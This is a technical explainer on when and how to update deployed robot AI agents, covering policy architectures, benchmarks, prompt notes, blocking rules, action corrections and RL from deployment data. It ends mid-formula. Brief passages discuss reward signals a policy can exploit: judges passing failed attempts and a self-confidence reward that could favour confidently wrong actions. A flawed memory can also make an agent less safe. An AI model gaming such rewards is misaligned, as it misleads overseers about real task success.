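# Updating Embodied AI Agents After Release: When to Change the Weights and Which Modules to Change

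## What a deployed embodied agent is made of and what can be changed

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives an environment, plans, and acts in it, through a robot body or in simulation. In many recent robots, the policy (the part that chooses the movements) is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Developers usually train it once, on recorded demonstrations, and then leave its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed while the robot is in use. Meanwhile, people rearrange rooms, buy different mugs, and ask for things in new words, and the robot's joints wear. Somebody then has to decide whether to change the agent and, if so, which part.

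In an invented example, a robot arm tidies the counter of a shared office kitchen. It has one camera on the wall and another on its wrist, and staff type requests such as "put the mug on the tray". In its first months it completes 85% of these requests.

### From instruction to movement

Suppose the arm runs on OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim, Finn and Liang introduced in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). The vision encoder first divides each camera image into 256 patches and outputs a list of numbers for each patch. The encoder consists of two pretrained networks that run side by side. DINOv2 contributes low-level spatial detail and SigLIP contributes higher-level meaning, according to *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes the model that OpenVLA-OFT extends. A small network called the projector converts the lists into the format the language model uses for words, and a second projector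 does the same for the arm's joint angles and gripper state.

Image patches, robot state and the words "put the mug on the tray" now form one sequence. The language backbone, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, combines them. The action head then turns the backbone's output into movement, with three numbers for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper at each time step. One pass yields eight time steps, and in Kim and colleagues' simulated tests the arm carried out all eight before the model processed new images. The original OpenVLA had no separate action head to retrain, because it produced each movement as a string of tokens from the language model's own vocabulary.

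The other model that comes up often in this field is π0, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). It combines PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, with a 300-million-parameter action head called the action expert. The action expert starts from random noise and refines it in ten small steps into a plan of 50 future actions. At each step the network outputs a direction v, and the plan A becomes A + 0.1·v. The whole computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, with 14 for the image encoders, 32 for the backbone and 27 for the ten refinement steps.

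| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 7 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Vision encoder | SigLIP and DINOv2, about 600 million | SigLIP, part of PaliGemma |
| Projector | three-layer network | one linear layer |
| Language backbone | Llama 2, 7 billion | Gemma, about 2 billion, part of PaliGemma |
| Action head | four-layer network, 151 million | action expert, about 300 million |
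| Actions per pass | 8 | 50 |

The two models join their parts differently, which affects what happens when only one part is retrained. In OpenVLA-OFT, the action head receives only the backbone's final output. In π0, the expert receives the backbone's internal features at every attention layer, so a change to the backbone alters the expert's inputs at each of those layers. Information flows only from the backbone to the expert. Freezing the action head or expert does not guarantee unchanged movements in either model, because its inputs change when anything upstream changes. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, split both models along these module boundaries and measured how much each part has to change under different shifts in conditions.

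### What sits around the policy

Many systems have an orchestrator, a separate language or vision-language model that plans and decides when to call the policy. Black and colleagues tested π0 with an orchestrator that issued short intermediate commands. In the kitchen, an orchestrator could turn "tidy up" into "pick up the mug" and then "put the mug on the tray".

This extra layer changes which disturbances reach the policy. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a high-level planner handled reworded instructions before they reached the action expert. The planner did not help when the camera was moved, and success fell by 78.8 points to 9.8%.

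A deployed agent usually has some memory too. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) describes an agent as a core model plus memory, tools and an interface. Memory consists of a short-term buffer that lasts for one episode and a long-term store that is kept afterwards. Tools are programs the agent can call. The interface is the code that assembles the prompt and converts the model's output into an action. The interface is easy to overlook, but changing the prompt template can alter the agent's behaviour as surely as changing the weights.

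### The fast loop and the slow loop

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) separates two timescales. In the fast loop, which runs over milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts and nothing about the agent changes. In the slow loop, which runs over hours to months, accumulated experience changes the agent itself. The paper writes the fast loop as a = π(x), where the current policy π chooses an action a from the current observation x, and the slow loop as a step from one whole agent state to the next.

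The short-term buffer changes during an episode, but Jiang doesn't count that as learning because the change doesn't last beyond the episode. The kitchen arm has been updated if it starts the next morning with a different grip because of yesterday's drops, but not if it just drops a mug and tries again.

The slow loop can change quite different things:

- the weights of the policy, in whole or in part
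- the long-term memory, for instance a note that the blue mug goes on the shelf
- tools and code, such as a new routine for opening the dishwasher
- the prompts and the interface around the model
- several of these at once

Jiang calls a loop parametric if it changes only weights, non-parametric if it changes only other parts, and mixed if it changes both. Nguyen and colleagues use a somewhat different list: policy, perception, memory, workflow, and body. Of these, purely digital agents lack only the body. A robot's software includes a description of the robot's body, covering calibration and the state of sensors and motors, and that description goes out of date as the hardware wears.

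*Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a scheme with five self-changing software components, which cover memory, tasks, predictions of the environment, the representation of the body, and the design of the model. In a sixth component, the hardware itself changes. The paper acknowledges that no existing system does all of this, so the scheme is better read as a list of possible changes than as a description of any robot in service.

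The surveys also disagree about what counts as "self-evolving". Jiang requires that the loop run without human intervention once started, learn from attempts by the current policy, leave changes that outlast the episode, and repeat. The agent itself must also supply at least one of the goals, the feedback or the update. Retraining the kitchen arm on fifty new demonstrations recorded by an engineer would not qualify. Feng and colleagues would call this adaptation, since it adjusts parameters within a given system. Nguyen and colleagues also require autonomy, but they allow a "passive" form triggered by outside data and control, which makes the distinction less clear. For an operator, the label matters less than whether a person reviews a change before the robot acts on it.

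Jiang also suggests why such loops are hard to use with robots. A model solving maths problems can quickly sample many answers and treat the majority answer as probably right. Arm trajectories have no equivalent check, and every physical attempt takes time and requires resetting the scene. Simulation eases both problems. Jiang inferred these comparisons from studies that each covered one field and has not tested them directly.

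### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning continues training an existing network on new examples. For robots, these are usually demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the arm, and training reduces the difference between the network's actions and the demonstrator's. Kim and colleagues minimized the average absolute difference. Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations. The policy attempts the task, a reward marks success or failure, and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. This takes many attempts and a reliable way to judge success.

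Both methods can adjust every weight or only some. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. A layer that used to compute Wx then computes Wx + BAx. The number of trainable values is the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. Take a matrix 4,096 wide on both sides, the width that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as its example:

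- full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- LoRA at rank 32: 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 weights, or about 1.6%

B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the old one. If the update turns out badly, engineers can subtract BA to recover the original weights.

In *OpenVLA*, LoRA at rank 32 trained 97.6 million of the model's 7,188 million parameters and reached 68.2% success on a real arm, against 69.7% for full fine-tuning. The comparison used 33 attempts per method, with standard errors above seven points, so it rules out a very large drop in success but not a moderate one. "Trained with LoRA" does not always mean that only the LoRA matrices changed. Kim and colleagues trained 279 million parameters for OpenVLA-OFT, of which 111 million belonged to LoRA and nearly all the rest to a new action head, which they trained in full.

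Training an agent on new tasks risks forgetting, a loss of performance on earlier tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that can fetch juice from a fridge but fails after learning other tasks. The robot may have forgotten where the juice is or how to open the door. The paper measures forgetting as the success rate on a task just after learning it minus the success rate after later training, averaged over tasks. Replaying old demonstrations is one of several remedies.

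### What the standard benchmarks test

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO, has 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Three sets of ten tasks each vary one thing: in the Spatial set the arm must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its position, in the Object set the object to move changes, and in the Goal set the goal changes while the scene stays the same. The remaining hundred tasks mix all of these, and the ten longest form LIBERO-Long. Liu and colleagues designed the benchmark for robots that learn tasks one after another, but Kim and colleagues, like many others since, trained on all ten tasks of a set together. Their average of 97.1% over four sets therefore measures skill on familiar tasks and does not measure forgetting.

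CALVIN, by Mees, Hermann and colleagues (2021), tests whether a policy can follow chains of instructions. It has 34 tasks on four simulated desks, which differ in texture and in the position of the drawer, sliding door, button and switch. In the hardest version, the policy trains on three desks and is tested on the fourth, with instructions worded in ways it did not see in training. *Chain of World* (2026) describes the official test as 1,000 episodes of five sub-tasks each.

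SimplerEnv, or SIMPLER, is a simulator for testing policies trained on real robots. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tuned the simulated controllers so that the same commands move the arm in the same way, and pasted real backgrounds into the images. *GIFT* (2026) lists tasks such as picking up a Coke can and opening drawers on Google's robot, and putting a carrot on a plate on the smaller WidowX arm. Li and colleagues wanted the simulator to rank policies in the same order as real-robot tests, rather than reproduce exact success rates, and over about 1,500 episodes the simulated and real results correlated strongly. An operator needs such a ranking to compare a retrained policy with the one in service. But the two may differ by only a few points, and Li and colleagues caution that small differences between policies on a real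 robot are often just noise in the tests.

### What drifts after release

A deployed robot faces four kinds of change. Its surroundings change when the lighting shifts or someone moves furniture or bumps a camera. Its body changes through wear, repairs and sensor drift. People want it to do new tasks. Users, especially new ones, also word the same request differently.

Some of these have been easy to simulate. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, altered LIBERO's scenes in seven ways, one at a time. The test set holds 10,030 variants, and under the official protocol, which *DIVA* (2026) sets out, the policy trains only on the ordinary scenes. Success rates, in percent:

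| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 |

Newer policies do much better, though unevenly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the variants and 96.2% when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with rearranged objects. None of the seven changes covers a worn joint or a task the robot has never done, so the table probably understates how much performance can drop over years of use.

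Much of the apparent tolerance for new wording in the wording row came from models ignoring the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on the Object tasks barely changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to keep fetching the original item. This problem would show up quickly on a real kitchen counter, where the same scene can prompt several different requests.

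How much a change in lighting hurts performance depends heavily on the agent's cameras. OpenVLA-OFT lost 11 points under changed light, while a version without the wrist camera lost 27. Fei and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrist camera's close-up view, which changes less when the room changes.

In the invented kitchen, the building manager replaces the warm lamps with bright white ones. In the same month, a new team moves in and types "clear that cup away" where the old staff typed "put the mug on the tray". The arm's success rate falls from 85% to 60%. The log records the failures but not their causes. Benchmark figures can't show how much of the loss comes from each change, because they come from changes made one at a time, and a single failed request may result from both. Retraining the vision encoder or the backbone might help. So might having the orchestrator rewrite each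 request in the old staff's words, which would leave the policy's weights unchanged.

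## Whether to change the weights at all

The kitchen arm now completes 60% of requests instead of 85%. This might be fixable without retraining. Several research groups leave a policy's weights alone and instead write notes for the orchestrator, block certain actions in software, or adjust the policy's movements before they reach the motors. These changes usually take fewer resources than training and are easier to undo, but they can't fix every problem.

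### Notes and context for the orchestrator

*ELITE* (Wei, Xia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of short written strategies, which starts empty. After each task, a vision-language model reviews the recorded attempt. It extracts steps worth repeating if the attempt succeeded, or the cause of the failure and a way to avoid it if the attempt failed. A second call to the model then adds, revises or removes entries so that near-duplicates don't accumulate.

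When the next task arrives, the model drafts a rough plan of three to six points. The system compares it with the plans behind the stored strategies and puts the four closest strategies into the planner's prompt. Because the system matches plans rather than instructions, a strategy can carry over between tasks that share few words. For example, when the model was asked to put a clean plate on the counter without any retrieved strategies, it tried to wash the plate without first putting it in the sink. It used the sink when given two retrieved strategies about a spatula and a washcloth.

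In simulated households, where the agent met each task only once, success rose from 52% to 61% on the EB-ALFRED benchmark and from 62% to 67% on EB-Habitat. On long tasks, success rose from 49% with an empty pool of notes to 66% after fifty tasks, though that test included tasks the agent had already seen. The choice of notes mattered. The agent completed 73% of the average long task with four matched notes and 68.5% with the whole pool in the prompt. With four random notes it completed 62%, about the same as with no notes.

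*Evolvable Embodied Agent for Robotic Manipulation via Long Short-Term Reflection and Optimization* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. It keeps general principles, drops suggestions that concern only the current task, and caps the number of notes. Both systems chose from ready-made actions such as "pick and place" and neither was built on a VLA, so these results concern planning mistakes and provide little evidence about clumsy grasps.

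*Self-Evolving Embodied Agents via Skill-Harness Evolution* (2026) introduces SHAPER, which places a frozen VLA, π0, under a frozen 27-billion-parameter planner. SHAPER stores a page of written guidance and a short Python function that selects which past images and results go into the planner's prompt. To improve them, it runs the agent on a few practice tasks. The planner's model, under a different prompt, compares the images before and after each command, summarizes what went wrong, and proposes new guidance and then a new function. SHAPER keeps the versions that score best on a small validation set, and the text and code then stay fixed for all later tasks.

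The main test used 800 held-out episodes from VLABench, a tabletop benchmark whose instructions often imply the goal without stating it:

| System | Success |
|---|---|
| π0 alone | 23.25% |
| π0 fine-tuned on SHAPER's 15 practice episodes | 24.0% |
| Planner with its starting guidance, plus π0 | 28.25% |
| The same with evolved guidance | 33.5% |
| The same with evolved guidance and context function | 34.5% |

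Fifteen episodes is very little for fine-tuning, so the comparison is useful to someone who has only fifteen recordings but doesn't show that notes beat training on a normal amount of data. The one-point gain from the context function could also be due to chance. The function helped more on a second benchmark, where the agent moves around to answer spatial questions. New guidance raised accuracy from 32.5% to 41.1%, and the new function raised it to 49.8%. The old function kept only the five latest images, so in one episode the agent lost an image of a mirror reflection that it needed later.

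Much of the evolved guidance was about working around the policy's quirks: using short standard commands, giving exact object names, and changing the command if the last one achieved nothing. The trouble with "clear that cup away" in the kitchen looks like this kind of problem. SHAPER has not yet been tested on a real robot.

### Rules that block actions

An agent can have the right note in its prompt and still make the mistake. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Breaking a rule there, such as focusing on the thermometer before the test object, can end the episode at once. Agents broke such rules in 70% of episodes, whether or not the correct rule was in the prompt.

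MetaAct turns the lesson into a program. A language model fills in a form using one of six rule types, such as "do X once before Y" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing", and a fixed compiler converts the form into a check. The system then runs the check on logged episodes. It accepts the rule if it blocks at least one action in at least 30% of failed episodes, at most 10% of actions in successful episodes, and at most 15% of the actions that had an effect in successful and near-successful episodes. From the next task on, the check runs before every action and either removes forbidden actions from the list of available actions or returns them to the planner with an explanation.

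Violations fell to zero in ScienceWorld. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they fell from 40% to 1%, compared with 39% when the rule was given as text. Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same check that blocked them, so figures near zero are expected. The increases in task scores, of 10.1 and 8.0 points, are better evidence.

Rules can also do harm. An early candidate, built only from failures, wrongly blocked 61% of successful episodes, so the system now looks at successes too. Combining about 33 rules with overlapping scopes raised the share of blocked actions from 35% to 51%. The test environments were all text-based, with discrete actions. In the kitchen, a check like this would fit between the orchestrator and the policy, where it could stop the command "put the mug on the hob" but not a bad grasp.

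### Corrections to the movement itself

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Dejavu*, store past attempts step by step, with the image features, the policy's action and the instruction. At each step of a new task, the system looks through attempts with similar instructions for a moment that resembles the current scene. It passes that moment to a small correction network, which outputs an adjustment Δa. The robot then carries out

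a = a₀ + Δa,

where a₀ is the frozen policy's action. Before deployment, Wu and colleagues train the correction network by reinforcement learning. The reward is high when the next camera image resembles what came next in the retrieved attempt. During use this network is frozen too, and only the store grows, by adding successful attempts.

On a real AgiBot G1 robot with four tasks, the average success rate rose from 25.8% to 50.8% with up to 300 stored steps per task, and to 70.2% with up to 1,000. Each step took 1.5 milliseconds longer, but episodes became shorter overall. Copying the action from the most similar stored step lowered the success rate to 18.2%. Two other methods, which updated the main network's weights, reached 39.5% and 26.2% with the same amount of robot interaction.

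Learned correctors warrant some caution. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a different corrector around a frozen VLA and found a benefit on only one of four simulated tasks. On that task, the policy would have completed about two-thirds of the "rescued" attempts anyway. A simple timer that made the arm back off along a scripted path did about as well as the learned system. Wu and colleagues did not try a scripted retreat, but they did test a correction network without memory, which reached 31.2%, so the memory probably matters.

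A system can also use memory to decide when to check the policy's actions. *FastHarness* (2026) uses experience from earlier episodes to choose which of a frozen VLA's proposed actions a larger model should review before the robot moves.

### Modules with version numbers

*Learning Without Losing Identity* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner fixed and puts everything that learns into separate "embodied capability modules", such as one for grasping. Each module has defined inputs and outputs, a written description and a version number. Once enough experience has built up, the system makes a new version and tests it on held-out recent tasks. It deploys the new version only if it meets a minimum score, and it keeps the old one. At the next task, the planner picks from the current versions, and a separate layer checks each action against fixed safety limits.

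On six simulated tabletop tasks, success rose from 32.4% to 91.3% over 20 iterations. With the modules frozen, it stopped at 41.2%.

The modules may themselves contain neural networks, and the 91.3% depends on training them, although this approach is often described as an alternative to retraining the agent. Reinforcement learning alone reached 78.4%, imitation of demonstrations 69.1%, and rewriting the modules' code with a language model 72.8%. Qin and colleagues also tried keeping the modules fixed and changing the planner's prompts and reasoning steps. This reached 84.7%, more than any single way of updating the modules, but the results varied much more between runs. The version numbers and the test before release are useful to an operator whether or not a module contains a network.

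### Can a frozen policy gain a skill?

The main argument for training is that a system around a frozen policy can avoid the policy's failures but can't give it a skill it lacks. In SHAPER, the action is a = A(y, o), where A is the frozen policy, y the planner's command and o the current observation. Notes, context and rules can change only y. If no command gets the policy to pull open a dishwasher door, better notes won't help. The system's success rate can't exceed what the policy achieves under the best possible sequence of commands.

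Dejavu doesn't fit this argument, because it adds Δa to the action after the policy has chosen it. The combined movement may be one the policy would never produce under any command. On the hardest real task, putting an object in a drawer, the success rate rose from 5.3% to 58.7%, which looks a lot like acquiring a skill.

Dejavu still involves training, but Wu and colleagues trained an added correction network before deployment instead of updating the policy. The network makes only small adjustments to the policy's actions, and performance dropped when it predicted whole actions instead. The frozen policy also sometimes succeeded at the drawer task. Dejavu therefore shows that a trained correction network and a memory can make a weak skill reliable, but not that they can produce a movement when neither the policy nor the memory contains anything similar.

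Two other routes get around the ceiling without training. If the robot's controller accepts programs, a language model can write a new routine, as it does in Qin and colleagues' modules. A strong orchestrator can also move the arm itself. In *ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly on ten simulated two-armed tasks and succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 2.9% for π0.5, a successor of π0 adapted to that benchmark. The argument for training is therefore weaker than it was when language models could only plan. A capable enough orchestrator may be able to perform the missing skill immediately, but slowly and with many model calls.

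Training is also limited, because an agent that learns only from its own attempts can improve only skills it can already partly perform. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own method. An agent that never succeeds at a skill needs demonstrations, a program or help from another controller.

### Changing prompts and weights together

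Cai and colleagues' system, ESI, updates both. GPT-6 Astra, the orchestrator, issues a command such as "Left arm: Grasp red block". The policy, π0.5, proposes a stretch of movement, and the orchestrator accepts it, corrects it or steers the arm itself. After each round of 200 episodes, the system can make three changes:

- rewrite the orchestrator's guidance in light of recurring failures
- turn improvised commands that keep coming up into standard ones
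- train all the policy's weights on stretches of movement that worked, including the orchestrator's corrections

ESI never changes the language model's own weights. It raised average success to 49.4%, from 29.7% for the same orchestrator with the original policy and prompts. Out of 197 matched cases, ESI succeeded in 55 where the original setup failed, and failed in 18 where the original succeeded. Success at filling a pen holder fell from 35% to 5%, which an operator who looked only at the average would have missed.

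To separate the contributions, Cai and colleagues undid one change at a time on 100 cases:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 52% |
| Original guidance | 41% |
| Free-form commands instead of standard ones | 50% |
| Original policy weights | 29% |

The weights mattered most and the guidance came second. The standard commands made a difference of two cases, which could easily be chance. With new guidance and the old weights, the system scored 29%, about the same as the unimproved system on the larger set. This suggests that the new prompts helped little until the policy could carry them out. That conclusion is tentative because the undo tests ran on later software than the 52% reference, and 20 of the old-weights runs timed out and counted as failures. The prompts and command list also stayed fixed while the policy learned in the three training rounds behind these results.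 The experiment shows that the parts work well together, but it doesn't test the full loop in which all of them change every round.

Training also made the agent less dependent on its expensive orchestrator. In the 41 cases that the agent completed both before and after the changes, the orchestrator's movement steps fell from 79 to 30 per episode.

Combining the two kinds of update creates extra maintenance. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) alternated between improving recovery programs and training the policy, and raised success on the RoboTwin benchmark from 79% to 93%. As the policy improved, it began to fail in ways that the existing programs didn't cover, so the agent had to revise the programs in each round.

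### What each kind of change costs

| | Notes and context | Blocking rules | Retrieved steps | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a change | $2–3 of model calls per SHAPER run, plus simulation | about 21,000 tokens per task type in ScienceWorld | one training run at the start, then storage | in ESI, 200 episodes and 6,000 training steps on 16 accelerators per round |
| Cost in use | longer prompts, sometimes an extra planning call | almost nothing per check, but more replanning | 1.5 ms per step in Dejavu | none |
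| Takes effect | at the next task (ELITE) or after a short search (SHAPER) | after replay on logs | at the next task | after collection, training and testing |
| To undo it | delete the text | switch off the rule | remove the stored attempt | reload the old weights |
| Inspection | easy to read, but the agent may ignore it | easy to read and to test on logs | easy to trace to an attempt, but the correction itself is opaque | only through new attempts |
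| Ceiling | the policy's best under any command | the same | near the policy's movements and the stored ones | whatever the training data covers |

Reloading old weights is technically simple, but it discards everything else the agent learned from the update. If lessons are stored as notes in memory instead, an operator can delete a bad one and keep the rest. That advantage shrinks as the memory grows, because a flawed note can influence many later tasks before anyone notices it, and accumulated memory can make the agent behave less safely.

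The evidence favours first trying methods that leave the weights unchanged, mostly because trying them takes few resources. It doesn't show that these methods can improve an agent more than training can, because the comparisons in which they beat training gave the trained models very little data or interaction.

### Where to start in the kitchen

For the kitchen arm, a sensible order would be:

1. **Repeat the failed requests in the old staff's words, under the new lamps.** If the arm now succeeds, the orchestrator needs a note that "clear away" means "put on the tray". The policy can stay as it is.
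2. **Check the commands in the remaining failures.** A wrong object, a wrong order or a useless repetition calls for a note. If the orchestrator keeps ignoring the note, or if one mistake would be serious, use a blocking rule.
3. **Where the command was right and the arm still missed, try a scripted retreat and a second attempt.** Compare this with letting the policy carry on undisturbed, since some of those attempts would have succeeded anyway.
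4. **Consider training if correct commands keep failing.** Test the same movement under several wordings, about twenty times each. Even zero successes in twenty leaves room for a true success rate of up to about 14%, so a handful of failures proves little.

Suppose the first step brings success back to 72%, and in most of the remaining failures the gripper closes beside the mug whatever the wording. Notes have then helped as much as they can. Two other signs of this limit are that the pool of notes keeps growing while success on new requests stays flat, and that the orchestrator has to steer the arm itself more and more often. The first suggests that the problem isn't in the instructions, and the second that the orchestrator is supplying, on every request, a skill the policy could learn once.

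If someone asks the arm to do a task it has never done, such as emptying the dishwasher, the operator can skip most of this. The arm needs demonstrations unless the orchestrator can program or steer the movement itself. After any training, the existing notes and rules need retesting, because they were written for a policy that failed in different ways.

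## Turning deployment experience into a training signal

In the invented kitchen, the arm still closes its gripper beside the mug in most of its remaining failures. Its log now holds several hundred attempts that might be useful for training, but the recordings contain only images and movements, with no labels showing which attempts worked. Nguyen and colleagues observe that most robots discard much of their experience.

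A simulator can check an object's coordinates and report success at once, but on a real counter a person has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. Some of the tasks below also take up to fifteen minutes per attempt, plus the time a person needs to reset the scene. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a training day on which 96 robots each delivered a labelled attempt about every four minutes, so the operators judged and reset about 24 attempts a minute, or roughly 10,000 over the day. A single kitchen arm with thirty requests a day would need about eleven months to collect as many.

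### Where feedback comes from

The simplest training signal is a success label. A person watches the attempt and marks it as a success or a failure. People usually get the outcome right, but the label doesn't identify the cause. If a mug slips after forty seconds, the cause may be a poor grasp thirty seconds earlier. Labels also depend on the criterion. A T-shirt folded with its collar underneath may pass one standard and fail a stricter one. Automatic rules have the same weakness. *EVOLVE-VLA* (Bai, Gao and Shou, 2025) shows a simulator counting a book as shelved because its coordinates fall in the right range, although the book isn't properly inside the shelf.

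An intervention carries more information, because the person who takes over the robot also demonstrates what it should have done. But human operators fail too. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six operators controlling the robots by hand completed about 81% of trials over five tasks, while the trained policies eventually reached 97%. Corrections can also pass on one person's habits. On the three harder tasks, training on corrections from a single robot could leave the policy worse than it was after training on ordinary demonstrations.

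Learned progress estimates replace the person with a model that predicts how much of the task is done. That model also needs training labels, and *ProgressVLA* (2026) derives them from elapsed time, so the frame halfway through a demonstration is labeled half done. This is reasonable for smooth expert demonstrations, but a deployed robot pauses, retries and sometimes undoes its own work, which makes elapsed time a poor measure of progress.

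A vision-language judge is a general model that scores a video of the attempt against the instruction. It sometimes passes failed attempts and fails successful ones. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for this kind of reasoning. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey still hanging above the towel, but two out of five to one in which the robot opened the drawer as asked. If training uses such scores, false passes reinforce the wrong behaviour and false failures weaken the learning signal.

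*Trust Your Instincts* (2026) uses the VLA's own confidence as the reward for reinforcement learning, so it needs no outside judge. The risk is that a policy would be rewarded for confidently reaching for the wrong mug.

### From one label per attempt to a label per movement

RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, uses success labels to identify which movements within each attempt helped. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) used it to train the model of the same name, a later and larger relative of π0.

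Every task uses the same reward. Each time step gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 0 if the attempt succeeds and −C if it fails, where C is a large penalty. The return R_t is the sum of these rewards from step t to the end. In a successful attempt, it equals minus the number of steps left.

A separate network, the value function, learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It outputs a probability for each of 201 possible returns, and its estimate, V, is the average of those returns weighted by their probabilities. Amin and colleagues train the network on all the attempts collected so far, including the failures, so V reflects both how long the rest of the task is likely to take and the risk of failure.

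The advantage of a stretch of N steps compares what happened with what V predicted:

A_t = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is the observation at step t. The method reduces the advantage to a binary label I_t, which is 1 if A_t exceeds a threshold ε and 0 otherwise. In initial training, Amin and colleagues set ε for each task at the 30th percentile of the predicted values.

Suppose the kitchen arm is reaching for a mug and V predicts 120 more steps, so V(o_t) = −120. Take a stretch of 50 steps and a threshold of zero:

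| What the arm does in 50 steps | V afterwards | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the mug cleanly | −60 | −50 − 60 + 120 = +10 | positive |
| Closes the gripper beside the mug and must retry | −110 | −50 − 110 + 120 = −40 | negative |
| Pushes the mug to the edge of the counter | −400 | −50 − 400 + 120 = −330 | negative |

The attempt in the middle row may still succeed. If engineers had kept whole successful attempts as training examples, the policy would have learned the missed grasp too.

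RECAP trains the policy on all the recorded movements, good and bad, and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to its input. The loss for an action a, given observation o and instruction ℓ, is

−log π(a | o, ℓ) − α·log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

so the policy learns to act both with and without the label. In practice, Amin and colleagues leave the label out at random instead of tuning the weight α. When the robot goes back to work, the input always contains "Advantage: positive". Mathematically, this amounts to taking the mix of behaviour in the data and keeping the part that carried a positive label. The robot doesn't need to run the value function during use, so the update adds no delay.

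The full procedure is:

1. Train the value function and the policy on a large collection of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, with every label set to positive.
3. Deploy it, label each attempt as a success or failure, and let an expert take over where useful.
4. Retrain the value function on everything collected for the task, recompute the labels, and retrain the policy.
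5. Deploy again and repeat.

Expert corrections always count as positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that experts aren't always optimal, and they regard corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes. Each round restarts from the networks of step 1 rather than those of the previous round, because this avoided gradual drift. A round took between 20 and 520 GPU-hours, and about 200 on average.

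Compared with fine-tuning on curated demonstrations, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful runs per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. RECAP used moderate amounts of data. For T-shirts, two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without any corrections, raised throughput by 50%. For box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with interventions. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled in the second, so an operator might have abandoned the method after one round.

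Another experiment resembles the kitchen's problem more closely. When a shirt started in a particular awkward position, the robot often failed to fold it with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its data. The results therefore show that a robot can improve in its own workplace, which is what the kitchen operator wants, but not how much of the improvement would carry over to another building.

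The yes-or-no label did better than two standard alternatives on the same laundry data. Advantage-weighted regression, which weights each action it copies by its advantage, produced much slower policies. PPO, which changes action probabilities in small steps, needed such a tight limit on each step that it barely improved on the starting policy. Training on only demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous attempts, also gave worse results.

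### Learning while the robots work

RECAP collects a batch, stops to retrain, and repeats. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) update the policy while the robots keep working. They ran 16 dual-arm AgiBot G1 robots on eight tasks with one shared policy, built like π0.5. Four tasks involved restocking grocery shelves, freezers and coolers. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each.

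Training begins offline, on demonstrations, attempts by older policies, and "play data" in which people explored ways to fail. The robots then work for four hours, which gives about 60 robot-hours of new data. They upload successes, failures and interventions to one pool, and the central computer sends them a new policy every 50 training steps. During these four hours, training changes only the action expert, while the language backbone and vision encoder stay fixed.

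The reward is 1 for a successful finish and 0 otherwise. In a five-minute task, this leaves thousands of steps with no feedback at all. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own account, gives the example of a late failure in tea making that began with a poor grasp. To pass information back to earlier steps, the system trains a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates how well things will turn out if the robot takes action a in situation s. The training target for Q is

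y = r + γ^H · quantile_τ(V(s′))

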